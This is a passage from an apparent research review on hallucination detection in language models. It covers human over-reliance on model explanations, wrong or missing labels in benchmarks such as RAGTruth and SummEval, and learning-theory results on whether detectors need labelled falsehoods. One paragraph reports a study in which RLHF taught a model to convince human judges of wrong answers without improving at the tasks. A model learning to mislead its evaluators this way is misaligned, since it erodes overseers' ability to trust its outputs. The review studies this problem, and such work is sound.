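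Some participants had the full article, some saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and others read a model's explanation. The paragraphs saved time, and people judged the answers about as accurately as with the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people accepted more wrong answers. However, the model had been prompted to justify every answer, including the false ones. The experiment therefore shows the danger of one-sided explanations. A critic trained to look for errors might do less harm.

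*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues provide weaker evidence of over-reliance. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, although the second change was not statistically significant. The researchers interpret this as over-reliance, but unlike in the study by Jain and colleagues, the suggestions did not make people less accurate when the model was wrong.

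The best form of help also changes as people gain experience. In a later round, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. The raters' individual accuracy without help, measured on all the sentences, had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotes and search results no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and output that included the model's verdicts and confidence made the raters less accurate.

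Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The raters who saw the model's evidence included people from previous rounds, while the 89.3% figure came from the first round. In the later round, experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, about halfway between those two figures.

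## How errors in the feedback affect the measured gains

Most measured gains in detection are gains in agreement with labels, and some of those labels are wrong. A detector trained on wrong labels learns to give wrong verdicts, and errors in the test labels lower its score when its verdict is right. If the same annotators or the same model labelled both sets, the detector can score well by repeating their mistakes, which hides the harm done by the wrong training labels.

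### How one missed error changes the score

Suppose the annotator of the bridge example marks "1923" but overlooks "carries trams", which the source does not support.

| Detector's verdict | Span-F1 with the incomplete label | Span-F1 with the complete label |
|---|---|---|
| "1923" and "carries trams" | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| "1923" | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The first verdict is correct, but 13 of its 17 characters count as a false alarm because the label is incomplete. As a result, the worse detector ranks first.

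The same omission also harms training. If a token classifier gives "trams" a 0.8 probability of being hallucinated, the missing label makes the loss for that word −log 0.2 = 1.61, and training lowers the probability. With the correct label, the loss would be 0.22. In GRPO, a group of these two verdicts would give the correct one an advantage of −1.

Random errors in the feedback largely average out, as they do with a teacher model, but a detector will learn any consistent omission, such as failing to flag unsupported additions.

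Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how label errors affect training and testing separately. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains answers to questions about supplied texts, and several people labelled each answer. Labelling is hard enough that a single trained annotator was right only about 77% of the time. The researchers made corrupted copies of the labels. In some, they changed 15% of the labels, either at random or to match annotators who had dissented from the majority. In another, a language model supplied all the labels, and 74.9% of them were correct.

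A 7B model fine-tuned on the clean labels reached an F1 of 66.3 on clean test labels. Training on the corrupted copies lowered it to between 63.1 and 64.3, a small loss given how many labels were wrong. The study reports no repeated runs, so the differences between types of corruption may be noise.

Wrong test labels distorted the results much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with three examples, scored 69.2 on the human test labels and 92.9 on the model-written ones. The model-written labels apparently came from the same model, prompted without the examples. The fine-tuned detector scored 66.3 on the human labels and 70.8 on the model-written ones, so switching to model-written labels widened Claude's lead from 3 points to 22.

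### Errors that annotators miss

Researchers can find missed errors by having a language model check human-labelled data and asking people to settle the disagreements. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, using summaries whose original annotators had described the errors in words. They told a model to suggest as many possible errors as it could, then checked the suggestions themselves. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had considered free of errors, 128 contained at least one.

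The researchers dropped 181 examples because they could not decide whether a suggested error was real, so the remaining examples are more clear-cut than the task as a whole. Two people who checked the same 150 examples agreed on 88% of them.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two older summarization datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged every summary, giving a reason and quoting the first hallucinated passage they found. Two people then adjudicated disagreements among the two models and the original label, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

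| Verdict shared by both models, against the original label | QAGS-C: adjudicators agreed with the models | SummEval: adjudicators agreed with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Consistent with the source | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Either | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

The adjudicators accepted almost every error that both models reported, but were less willing to clear a summary that the original annotators had faulted. A single dissenting model was less reliable. Across the two datasets, the adjudicators sided with GPT-5 Mini in 4 of the 22 cases where it alone disagreed with the label, and with Gemini in 26 of 35 such cases.

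The adjudication method probably favoured the models. The two adjudicators had co-written the study, and they saw the models' reasons and quoted passages before deciding. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing a model's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate when the model was wrong. The adjudicators also applied their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, and two of the five votes came from the models.

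The 87% figure comes only from the SummEval cases that the adjudicators reviewed. Atasoy and colleagues extrapolated from those cases to the other 142 when they estimated that GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the whole dataset rose from 88.7% to 91.0%. They did not recheck summaries on which both models and the original label agreed, so any errors shared by all three remain uncorrected.

Missed errors can make a good detector look useless. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked the answers section by section, and GPT-5 then looked for further errors. Medical experts or professional fact-checkers adjudicated 834 sections, nearly all of which had received conflicting judgments earlier.

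Judged against the medical experts' decisions, an individual first annotator found only 21% of the errors, though 87% of the errors they reported were real. Not all the missed errors were trivial. The experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments, before they saw any comments.

The choice of test labels had a very large effect on GPT-5's precision:

| Test labels | Precision | Recall |
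|---|---|---|
| Sections on which all first annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% |

The first annotators unanimously found an error in only six sections. GPT-5 caught five of them, but nearly all its other flags counted as false alarms. Adjudicators later reviewed those flags and found that most were correct.

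The 90% figure is probably too high for a new set of answers, because GPT-5's own flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators reviewed, and the adjudicators read its comments. New runs of GPT-5 that had not contributed to the pool had lower precision and recall but still found far more errors than an individual annotator.

The adjudicators' judgments are not definitive either. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections that both reviewed, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%. Because most of these sections contained errors, much of that agreement could have arisen by chance.

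Cecil and Freedman tried the same procedure on MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers. When GPT-5 flagged an error in a section that the dataset treated as correct, medical experts confirmed the error in 78% of cases. Some of these errors, such as the misclassification of a cheese in advice on what to eat during pregnancy, were outside the scope of the original annotation, which focused on clinical harm. Others were more serious, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis.

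Even careful annotators who follow the same instructions disagree. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had three trained people label 200 real chatbot conversations. When their labels were scored against one another, the average F1 was 73.8. A detector that reproduced one annotator's labels exactly would therefore score only about 74 against another's, so small differences between detectors near that level may reflect whose labels the test uses.

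### Automatic labels that apply the wrong standard

A model-written label can also be wrong because the model applies a different definition of hallucination than the researchers intended. Suppose a dataset's reference answer to "When did the bridge open?" is "1932", and a chatbot replies "In 1932, after six years of construction". Even if the construction time is correct, a judge model that compares the reply only with the reference may flag that detail as unsupported.

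Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how often this happens. They collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions from three small models, and a human annotator labelled each answer for factual correctness. The first annotator judged 499 answers sound and found hallucinations in the other 401. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed closely with the first (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

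The researchers gave each of seven model judges two prompts, one about faithfulness to the reference and another about factual correctness, which allowed true additions. The table shows the summed results for four of the judges.

| Judge | Sound answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Sound answers flagged, correctness prompt | Hallucinations missed, faithfulness prompt | Hallucinations missed, correctness prompt |
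|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three-quarters of the sound answers, while Claude Opus 4.7, which apparently applied the prompt more loosely, flagged about a sixth. The correctness prompt made their results much closer. Much of the difference therefore came from how the models applied the faithfulness prompt rather than how well they could recognize falsehoods. The correctness prompt did not help Llama-3-8B, which missed most of the hallucinations with it.

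Valjakka and colleagues also checked that the wording of the standard mattered, not the prompt's length or structure. A short version of the correctness prompt worked about as well as the long one. In a separate test with the faithfulness prompt, deleting additional details from the answers cut the share of sound answers that were flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. A detector trained on labels of this kind would learn to treat true answers as suspect when they contain additional details.

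When a response is checked against a source text, unsupported additions count as hallucinations even if they are true, and models tend to miss them. In tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, the errors that models missed most often were true facts that the source did not contain. For example, a summary named the asteroid Ryugu when the article mentioned only "an asteroid". When annotators replaced such facts with false ones, the model under test detected 88% of the false replacements. A detector trained on a model's faithfulness labels may therefore learn to accept unsupported claims that match the model's prior knowledge.

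### Why GPT-5 has low precision on RAGTruth

Errors that the annotators missed may partly explain GPT-5's low precision on RAGTruth. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 has a span recall of 71.1% but a precision of only 30.7%. Niu and colleagues also measured a low span precision, 18.4%, for GPT-4-turbo in 2024. For every 100 characters that the annotators marked, GPT-5 flags about 232, of which about 71 are inside the marks and 160 outside. Those 160 may include correct statements flagged as errors, real errors that the annotators missed, and correct words next to a real error.

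Two relabellings of the RAGTruth test set suggest that the original annotators missed many hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both to test detectors. For RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 summaries and answers to questions, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues made the other, RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 of the 2,700 test responses. A language model audited every response, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 where it disagreed with the original annotation. They added 3,540 spans and found errors in 676 responses that previously had no marked spans.

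Many of the added errors are easy to overlook. In one case, 95 passengers and 5 crew members fell ill according to the source, but the response gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the response changes a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe". The largest group, 39% of the added spans, is generalizations that go beyond the source.

Yu and colleagues did not test GPT-5 on the new labels, but they did test LettuceDetect, the token classifier trained on RAGTruth's original spans. The table compares its span scores, using the large version for the original labels. (Yu and colleagues do not say which version they tested. The smaller one scores 2 to 6 points lower on the original labels.)

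| Test labels | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAGTruth | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 72.7 | 29.4 | 41.9 |
| RAGTruth++ (408 responses) | 91.2 | 13.5 | 23.5 |

LettuceDetect's precision is higher on RAGTruth-Enhance than on the original RAGTruth because some of its apparent false alarms were real errors. Its recall is much lower because it misses most of the errors that the original annotators also missed. The RAGTruth++ figures are harder to compare with the original ones because RAGTruth++ leaves out business overviews.

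These scores imply that RAGTruth-Enhance has about twice as much marked text as the original. Assuming the relabelling kept the original marks, GPT-5 would, by a rough estimate, overtake LettuceDetect on span-F1 if at least about one in seven of the characters GPT-5 seemed to flag wrongly belonged to a real error. For LettuceDetect, that share was between a fifth and a third, depending on the version. The ranking could therefore depend on the missing labels, although GPT-5 flags far more text and a smaller share of the flags that seemed wrong may be right.

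LettuceDetect's recall may have fallen because fine-tuning taught it the annotators' habits, including which errors they tended to leave unmarked. A simpler explanation is that the added errors could also be subtle and hard for any detector to find. A comparison with GPT-4o mini, a prompted model, gives some support to the first explanation. On RAGTruth++, GPT-4o mini flagged 63% of the responses that contain an error, while LettuceDetect flagged 23%, with similar precision (86% and 92%). At span level, though, GPT-4o mini's F1 was only 8.1, so it often flagged a faulty response without marking the right words.

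The way a model marks errors may account for more of GPT-5's low precision. If only the year is wrong in "The bridge opened in 1923", a detector that marks the whole phrase has found the error, but only 4 of the 25 characters it marked count as correct. Yu and colleagues' method, which splits a response into claims and has GPT-4o mini check each one, often marks whole sentences. On RAGTruth-Enhance, 78% of the responses it flagged contained an error, but only 40% of the characters it marked belonged to one. A detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth learns how much text the annotators usually marked, which raises its span-F1 even if it recognizes no more errors.

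Some of the false alarms are surely mistakes by the models. *LEMON*, a 2026 project on monitoring new models, used Qwen2.5-32B to label responses under RAGTruth's instructions. *LEMON* reports that most of the flagged spans in an audited sample were real hallucinations. The main error was flagging too much, and clear misses were rare. In the study by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, models often failed to recognize facts that followed from the source. They also flagged details that a summary had left out, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary stated. Even on the more complete labels, the best model had a precision of 66%.

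Mulakkayala and colleagues had three models judge 176 responses that their trained detector had flagged but RAGTruth's annotators had labelled free of hallucinations. The models judged 74%, 78% and 98% of them to be hallucinated. The researchers note that they cannot tell from their data whether the models or the annotators were right.

Fine-tuning does not always beat prompting, even when the same annotators label the training and test data. Chen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned 7B model scored higher than a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RAGTruth's questions (F1 of 67.1 against 61.7) but lower on TRIVIA+ (66.3 against 69.4). TRIVIA+ combines several votes into each label, which should leave fewer of the annotators' personal habits for a model to learn. However, its source texts are also longer, and the fine-tuned model fell behind mainly on texts of more than 5,000 characters. The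 two models scored about the same on the shortest texts.

A direct test would score GPT-5 and several fine-tuned detectors on the relabelled responses, with separate scores for finding an error and for marking the same words as the annotators. People would also need to check GPT-5's flags without knowing their source. In RAGTruth-Enhance, researchers used a language model to select responses for review and checked only 70 of those on which it agreed with the original annotation. The new labels may therefore favour the kinds of error that models detect. Measuring how much detectors learn from annotators' omissions would also require corrected training labels, but RAGTruth-Enhance covers only the test set.

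### Preferences for persuasive text

Raters are even more likely to miss errors when they compare whole answers, because they can prefer one answer without checking each statement in it. Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated each answer as a whole before judging its sections, and the two sets of judgments matched only loosely, with a correlation of −0.39 between an answer's overall rating and its share of faulty sections. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible rating had at least one section with an error. When an answer had only one or two sections and all of them were faulty, annotators most often rated it fully accurate.

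In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when the text sounded assertive. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score false statements that sound confident above true ones that sound hesitant. A detector built from that model would be worst at catching confidently stated errors, which readers are also most likely to believe.

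Training a generator on human approval can increase errors in human feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers under time pressure before and after the model was trained this way. The training made the model better at convincing them but not at the tasks, and they accepted more of its wrong answers. If the same people labelled those answers to train a detector, they would mark more of the hallucinations as true.

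## What learning theory says about the need for false examples

Labelled falsehoods are costly and the labels are often wrong, but Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector usually cannot learn from true statements alone, even with unlimited examples and time. They also proved that adding correctly labelled falsehoods makes learning possible, which they present as theoretical support for training from human feedback.

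### A model of detection

The model comes from a branch of learning theory called identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold founded in 1967. It has three parts:

- A numbered list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, which may be infinite. Each is the set of statements that would be true in that world. The detector knows the list and can check whether any statement belongs to any of the sets.
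- The set K of statements that are actually true. K is on the list, but the detector does not know which set it is.
- The set G of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

At each step, the detector receives one true statement. The order is arbitrary, but every member of K appears eventually. The detector may also check whether the model can produce particular statements, but only finitely many per step. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step on, even if it can never identify that step.

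Karbasi and colleagues illustrate this with numbers in place of statements. L₁ contains all positive whole numbers, L₂ the multiples of 2, L₃ the multiples of 3, and so on. Suppose K is L₂, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3, are odd.

The detector can discard L₃ as soon as it receives the number 2. But it can never discard L₁, the set of all numbers, because every even number is also in L₁. True examples can rule out a set that is missing one of them, but not a set that contains all of them and some false ones.

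A detector does exist for this collection, contrary to what Karbasi and colleagues say. It can guess that K consists of the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. Once 2 has appeared, that guess is right and never changes, even though L₁ still fits the examples.

### A collection that defeats every detector

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a collection that does cause failure. The collection is built from an endless list of statements a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. In one possible world, all the statements are true. For each statement, there is also a world in which only that statement is false.

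Suppose the model can produce every statement on the list. It then hallucinates in every world except the one where all of them are true. An opponent who chooses the order of the examples can defeat any detector:

1. The opponent shows a₂, a₃, a₄ and so on, but withholds a₁. These examples fit the world in which a₁ is false, so the detector must at some point guess that the model hallucinates. If it never does, it fails in that world.
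2. After that guess, the opponent shows a₁ and withholds the first statement that has not yet appeared. The examples now fit a world in which that statement is false, so the detector must guess "hallucinates" again.
3. The opponent repeats this forever.

Every statement eventually appears, so every statement is true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it hallucinates.

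### When true examples are enough

In 1980, Dana Angluin characterized the collections of sets that a learner can identify from true examples, meaning that it eventually settles on the true set K. This is possible exactly when every set L in the collection has a finite subset T, called a tell-tale, such that no set in the collection contains all of T and is also a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that K is a proper subset of L.

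The number 6 is by itself a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because every set in the collection that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. In the collection on which every detector fails, the all-true world has no tell-tale, because any finite group of statements omits some statement, and the world in which only that statement is false contains the whole group.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection from true examples is possible exactly when identification is. One half of the proof builds a detector from an identifier:

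1. At step t, the detector gives the examples so far to the identifier, which names a set.
2. It goes through the first t statements in a fixed list of all possible statements and checks which ones the model can produce.
3. If the model can produce one that is outside the named set, the detector guesses "hallucinates". Otherwise it guesses "does not hallucinate".

The identifier eventually outputs K and never changes its answer again. From then on, a model that produces only truths passes every check. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood appears somewhere in the list, so the detector finds it once t is large enough.

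The other half builds an identifier from a detector:

1. At step t, the identifier takes the sets L₁ to L_t and discards any that lack one of the examples seen so far.
2. It runs the detector on each remaining set, as if that set were the output of a language model.
3. It names the first set that the detector clears of hallucination.

Only finitely many sets come before K in the list. The identifier rejects any that lack a truth once that truth appears in the examples. Sets that contain every truth and some falsehoods fit all the examples, but the detector eventually reports that they hallucinate. K also fits all the examples, and the detector eventually reports that it does not hallucinate, so the identifier settles on K.

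Karbasi and colleagues treat this as an impossibility result because few collections meet Angluin's condition. Some natural collections do meet it. Any finite collection does, because for each smaller set, a tell-tale for L can include one statement that the smaller set lacks. The condition also holds under the rule that every question has exactly one right answer and one way to state it. Two different worlds then disagree on some question, so neither world's set of true statements can contain the other's. A detector that knows this rule can infer from "The bridge opened in 1932," without a label, that "The bridge opened in 1923" is false.

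A detector needs no labelled falsehoods if every statement has a negation and the detector eventually sees all the true statements, including the true negations. For example, the true statement "The bridge does not carry trams" gives the same information as the label "false" on "The bridge carries trams". In practice, texts rarely state what is not the case, so true examples leave many false statements unidentified.

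### Why labels make detection possible

In the second theorem, the detector eventually sees every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection is then possible for every countable collection of sets, meaning one whose sets can be numbered. The detector guesses "hallucinates" if the model can produce a statement already labeled "false", and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

The detector is right at every step if the model produces only truths. Otherwise, a falsehood the model can produce eventually appears with its label, and the detector is right from then on.

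This detector only compares the model's possible outputs with a list of known falsehoods. It does not use the true examples or the list of possible worlds, and it never has to classify an unlabelled statement.

An older theorem of Gold's gives a stronger result, that a learner can eventually identify K from the same labels. At each step, the learner guesses the first set in the collection that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong set before K disagrees with K about some statement, and the label on that statement eventually rules the set out. Once the learner has settled on K, it can judge any statement, including ones that have not yet appeared, but no one can tell from the labels alone when that has happened.

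### How far this supports human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary" for detection and that this need helps explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has succeeded. Their theorems support a narrower conclusion, partly because they are about whether a model ever hallucinates, while a practical detector judges individual outputs.

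In this theoretical setting, true examples are enough to judge any particular output. A detector can call the output false until it appears among the true examples. The detector is always right about a false output, which never appears, and is right about a true one once it appears, as it eventually will. The same rule works for any finite set of outputs, so the impossibility result depends on the language model having infinitely many possible outputs.

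That rule would be useless in practice because it flags every truth the detector has not yet seen. The detector in the second theorem has the opposite fault and passes every falsehood it has not yet seen labelled. Neither generalizes to new statements, which is the main thing a detector must learn to do from a dataset such as RAGTruth.

The theorems also put no limit on how many examples a detector may need. A detector that needs more labels than people could write in a million years still succeeds in the limit. The labels can come from people or models, since the proof uses only the fact that the labels are correct. A model with web search or a program that checks proofs would work as well as a human annotator if its labels were correct.

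Karbasi and colleagues defend simplifications such as clean data, unlimited computation and the absence of prompts by arguing that real conditions are harder. An impossibility result is more convincing when it holds under easy conditions. But the second theorem relies on the same conditions, so it is a weaker guide to what labels achieve in practice.

Some detectors, such as semantic entropy, do better than chance without any labelled falsehoods. This is consistent with the first theorem, which rules out a guarantee for every possible world and every model but not a detector that is usually right.

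The yes-or-no question also leaves out how often a model hallucinates. A model with one falsehood among billions of possible outputs counts the same as one that is wrong half the time. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could detect when the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) found that for any hallucination rate above zero, there is a collection of sets for which some generator can keep its long-run rate to that level but none can guarantee a lower one. These collections are uncountable, meaning no numbered list could contain all the sets in one, so they are outside the model of Karbasi and colleagues.

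Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that a generator can have a low hallucination rate and still produce many different falsehoods. If it repeats one truth 90 times and produces 10 different falsehoods once each, its hallucination rate is 10%, but 10 of its 11 distinct statements are false. A detector's measured performance could similarly depend on whether a test counts a repeated statement once or every time it appears.

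### One wrong label

The second theorem requires every label to be correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some labels are wrong, but a small example shows that the guarantee can fail after a single error.

Suppose two possible worlds differ only in whether the bridge carries trams, and each statement gets one label. In both worlds, the label on "The bridge carries trams" is "false", which is correct in one world and wrong in the other. All the other labels are correct. The detector sees the same labels in both worlds, so it cannot tell whether a model that makes this statement is hallucinating. If several annotators label each statement and most of them are right about it, a majority vote gives the correct label.

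Errors can do similar harm to a generator. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, constructed a collection for which an algorithm can learn from true examples to produce only new truths, but cannot do so if one false example is mixed in. They also showed that it matters whether the algorithm knows how many errors to expect. In their example, K has one of two forms:

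- all the whole numbers from some non-negative starting point upwards
- all the negative whole numbers, along with any selection of the others.

Suppose the algorithm knows that at most five examples are wrong. It produces larger and larger positive numbers until it has seen every number from −1 to −6. At least one of those six must be a correct example, so K has the second form and the algorithm can safely switch to negative numbers. If the number of errors is finite but unknown, all the negative numbers seen so far might be errors. Bai and colleagues proved that no algorithm succeeds in every case in this setting.

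The result does not carry over directly to detectors because these collections are uncountable and the task is generation. Earlier work on identification tolerated errors by limiting them. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes one approach from 1994 that allows infinitely many errors but controls their density, and another that requires every wrong example to be close to a true one.

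Chen and colleagues measured a small loss when they corrupted training labels. Errors do much more harm in the theoretical results because an opponent can put them wherever they do the most damage.

### Choosing which statements to label

A detector might need fewer labels if it could choose the statements. In the version that Bai and colleagues studied, the learner still sees true examples, but at each step it may also ask whether one statement of its choice is true. This is enough to identify any countable collection:

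1. At each step, the learner asks about the next statement in a fixed list of all statements.
2. It keeps one list of statements known to be true and another of those known to be false.
3. It names the first set in the collection that contains everything on the true list and nothing on the false list.

Each wrong set that comes before K differs from K on some statement. The learner reaches that statement after a fixed number of questions and eliminates the set. The time this takes depends on K but not on the order of the examples. An identifier can be turned into a detector, so detection is always possible too.

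A fixed number of questions, however, doesn't help the algorithm. Bai and colleagues proved this for generation by showing that the algorithm can answer the questions itself. It answers each one "no" until the statement appears among the true examples, then changes the answer to "yes". Because the number of questions is limited, the answers eventually stop changing, and by then they are all correct.

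By the same argument, if true examples alone are not enough for a detector on some collection, no fixed number of requested labels is enough either. For example, if at most one statement is false, a detector that requests labels for a thousand statements may still miss the false one. This partly answers how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, but only for a worst-case guarantee.

### Pairs in which one statement is false

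Feedback can also show that exactly one of two statements is true without showing which one. Li and colleagues studied learners that see only unordered pairs of one true and one false statement. The pairs together include every true statement but need not include every false one.

An easy problem can become impossible when a learner sees pairs of statements, one true and one false, without being told which is which. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, the statements a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are true and b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on are false. In the other, it is the reverse. A single true example would settle which world is real, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, {a₃, b₃} and so on fit both worlds, however many the learner sees.

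Pairs can also help when some of the data is wrong. Suppose exactly one statement is false and the learner has to find it. If the learner sees single examples that are all supposed to be true, but one may be wrong, an opponent can show every statement. That sequence is consistent with any one of the statements being false, because the false statement counts as the one error.

With pairs, every correct pair must contain the false statement. The learner counts how many pairs each statement is missing from and picks the one with the lowest count. Li and colleagues give an example in which the statements are numbers and the false one is 3. The learner sees these pairs:

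{3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}

The third pair is corrupted because both its members are true. The number 3 is missing from one pair, 0 and 4 from four each, and 1, 2 and 5 from five each. As more correct pairs arrive, the count of pairs missing 3 stays at one while all the other counts grow. The method works with any finite number of corrupted pairs, even if the learner does not know how many there are.

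Li and colleagues found that a learner can identify K from correct pairs exactly when two conditions hold. The first is Angluin's condition. The second is that any two possible worlds, if each contains a truth the other lacks, must share at least one truth and have no statement that is false in both.

The second part of that requirement matters because two kinds of pairs fit both worlds. One kind joins a statement true in both worlds with one false in both. The other joins a statement true only in the first world with one true only in the second. If some statement is false in both worlds, pairs of these two kinds can include every true statement without ever showing the learner which world is real.

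Realistic worlds would almost always fail this test, because many statements are false in all of them. A detector that learned only from unordered pairs would therefore also need some labels. One label can determine which statement is true in each of many pairs if shared statements link the pairs. If a and b have opposite truth values, and so do b and c, then a label on any one of the three determines the other two.

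Corrupted pairs make the requirement stricter. For a learner to tolerate k corrupted pairs, two such worlds must share at least 2k + 1 truths, and every smaller set must lack at least 2k + 1 statements of the tell-tale. The factor of two arises because a shared truth has no partner that fits both worlds, so any pair containing it must be an error in one world or the other, and an opponent can divide these errors between the two. For example, if two worlds share five truths, the learner can tell them apart despite two corrupted pairs but not despite three.

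If the number of corrupted pairs can grow without limit, the learner cannot tell any two worlds apart, even if errors become extremely rare. The opponent can repeat one pair that fits both worlds at nearly every step and include just enough errors to hide the useful pairs. Li and colleagues show that a learner can still succeed for some collections if new truths appear in correct pairs faster than errors accumulate.

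### Why a preference is not a labelled falsehood

Unlike an unordered pair, a preference shows which statement is judged more likely to be true, but both statements may still be true or both false. *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons* (Feng, Shu and colleagues, 2020) considers a judge who only compares how likely two items are to be positive, which here means true. In this setting, the judgment "A is more likely to be true than B" excludes only the case in which A is false and B is true.

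| What the feedback establishes | Possible cases |
|---|---|
| Separate labels for A and B | One |
| Exactly one of A and B is true | A true and B false; A false and B true |
| A is more likely to be true | Both true; both false; A true and B false |
| A is better overall | All four |

A judge comparing statements about a bridge that opened in 1932 may prefer "It opened in 1923" to "It opened in 1823" because the date is closer, although both are false. The judge may also prefer "It opened in 1932" to "It opened in the 1930s" because it is more precise, although both are true. If style also counts, the judge may prefer a well-written false statement to a clumsy true one.

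A preference therefore does not guarantee that A is true or that B is false, so it does not supply the negative examples that the second theorem requires. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually learns from rankings of whole outputs, although Karbasi and colleagues describe it as using explicit negative examples. The second theorem applies more directly to the human-marked spans in RAGTruth. The training pairs for HaluCheck also contain negative examples, but only because their makers already knew which answer was false.

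### Learning true from false by comparison

Preferences can still train a detector if some other information sets the threshold between true and false. Feng and colleagues showed that, under strong assumptions, the overall share of true statements is enough to set this threshold. They assume that statements are paired at random and that a judge compares the two only by whether they are true. A pair enters the data unless its first statement is false and its second is true.

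Let π be the share of statements that are true. The share of preferred statements that are true is π / (π + (1 − π)²), and the share of rejected statements that are true is π² / (π² + 1 − π).

| True statements overall | Preferred statements that are true | Rejected statements that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |

When hallucinations are rare, most rejected statements are true, so a detector that treated every rejected statement as false would learn from labels that were mostly wrong.

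Feng and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a share of the rejected statements from the preferred ones. Suppose half of all statements are true and the data contain 300 pairs. On average, the preferred group has 200 true statements and 100 false ones, while the rejected group has 100 true and 200 false. Subtracting half of the rejected group (50 true and 100 false) from the preferred group leaves 150 true statements and no false ones.

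The method applies this subtraction to the average training loss, so it never needs to know which individual statements are false. If f is the detector and ℓ(f(x), +) is its loss when statement x has the label "true", the corrected loss for a preferred statement x and a rejected statement x′ is

ℓ(f(x), +) − π ℓ(f(x), −) + ℓ(f(x′), −) − (1 − π) ℓ(f(x′), +).

Minimizing the average of this loss over enough random pairs gives a detector as good as one trained on labels. But if judges also reward style, the false statements no longer cancel out.

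A few labels can replace the known share. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) describes a method that sorts all the items by comparing them, then finds the boundary by binary search. With 1,000 statements, this takes roughly 10,000 comparisons but only about ten labels. The method works only if the comparisons are reliable and every truth ranks above every falsehood.

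In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. They showed that, under conditions such as a clear gap between the classes, a learner that can ask for both labels and comparisons can find the labels of all n examples with a number of questions that grows only as log n. Asking for labels alone can require exponentially more questions. This is a better theoretical argument for combining rankings with labels than anything in the limit model, because it bounds the number of questions needed.

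### Generating truths and recognizing them

In the limit model, producing truths is easier than detecting falsehoods. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of infinite sets, an algorithm that sees only true examples can eventually produce only new truths. Yet for many of the same collections, no detector can learn from true examples alone whether a generator makes errors.

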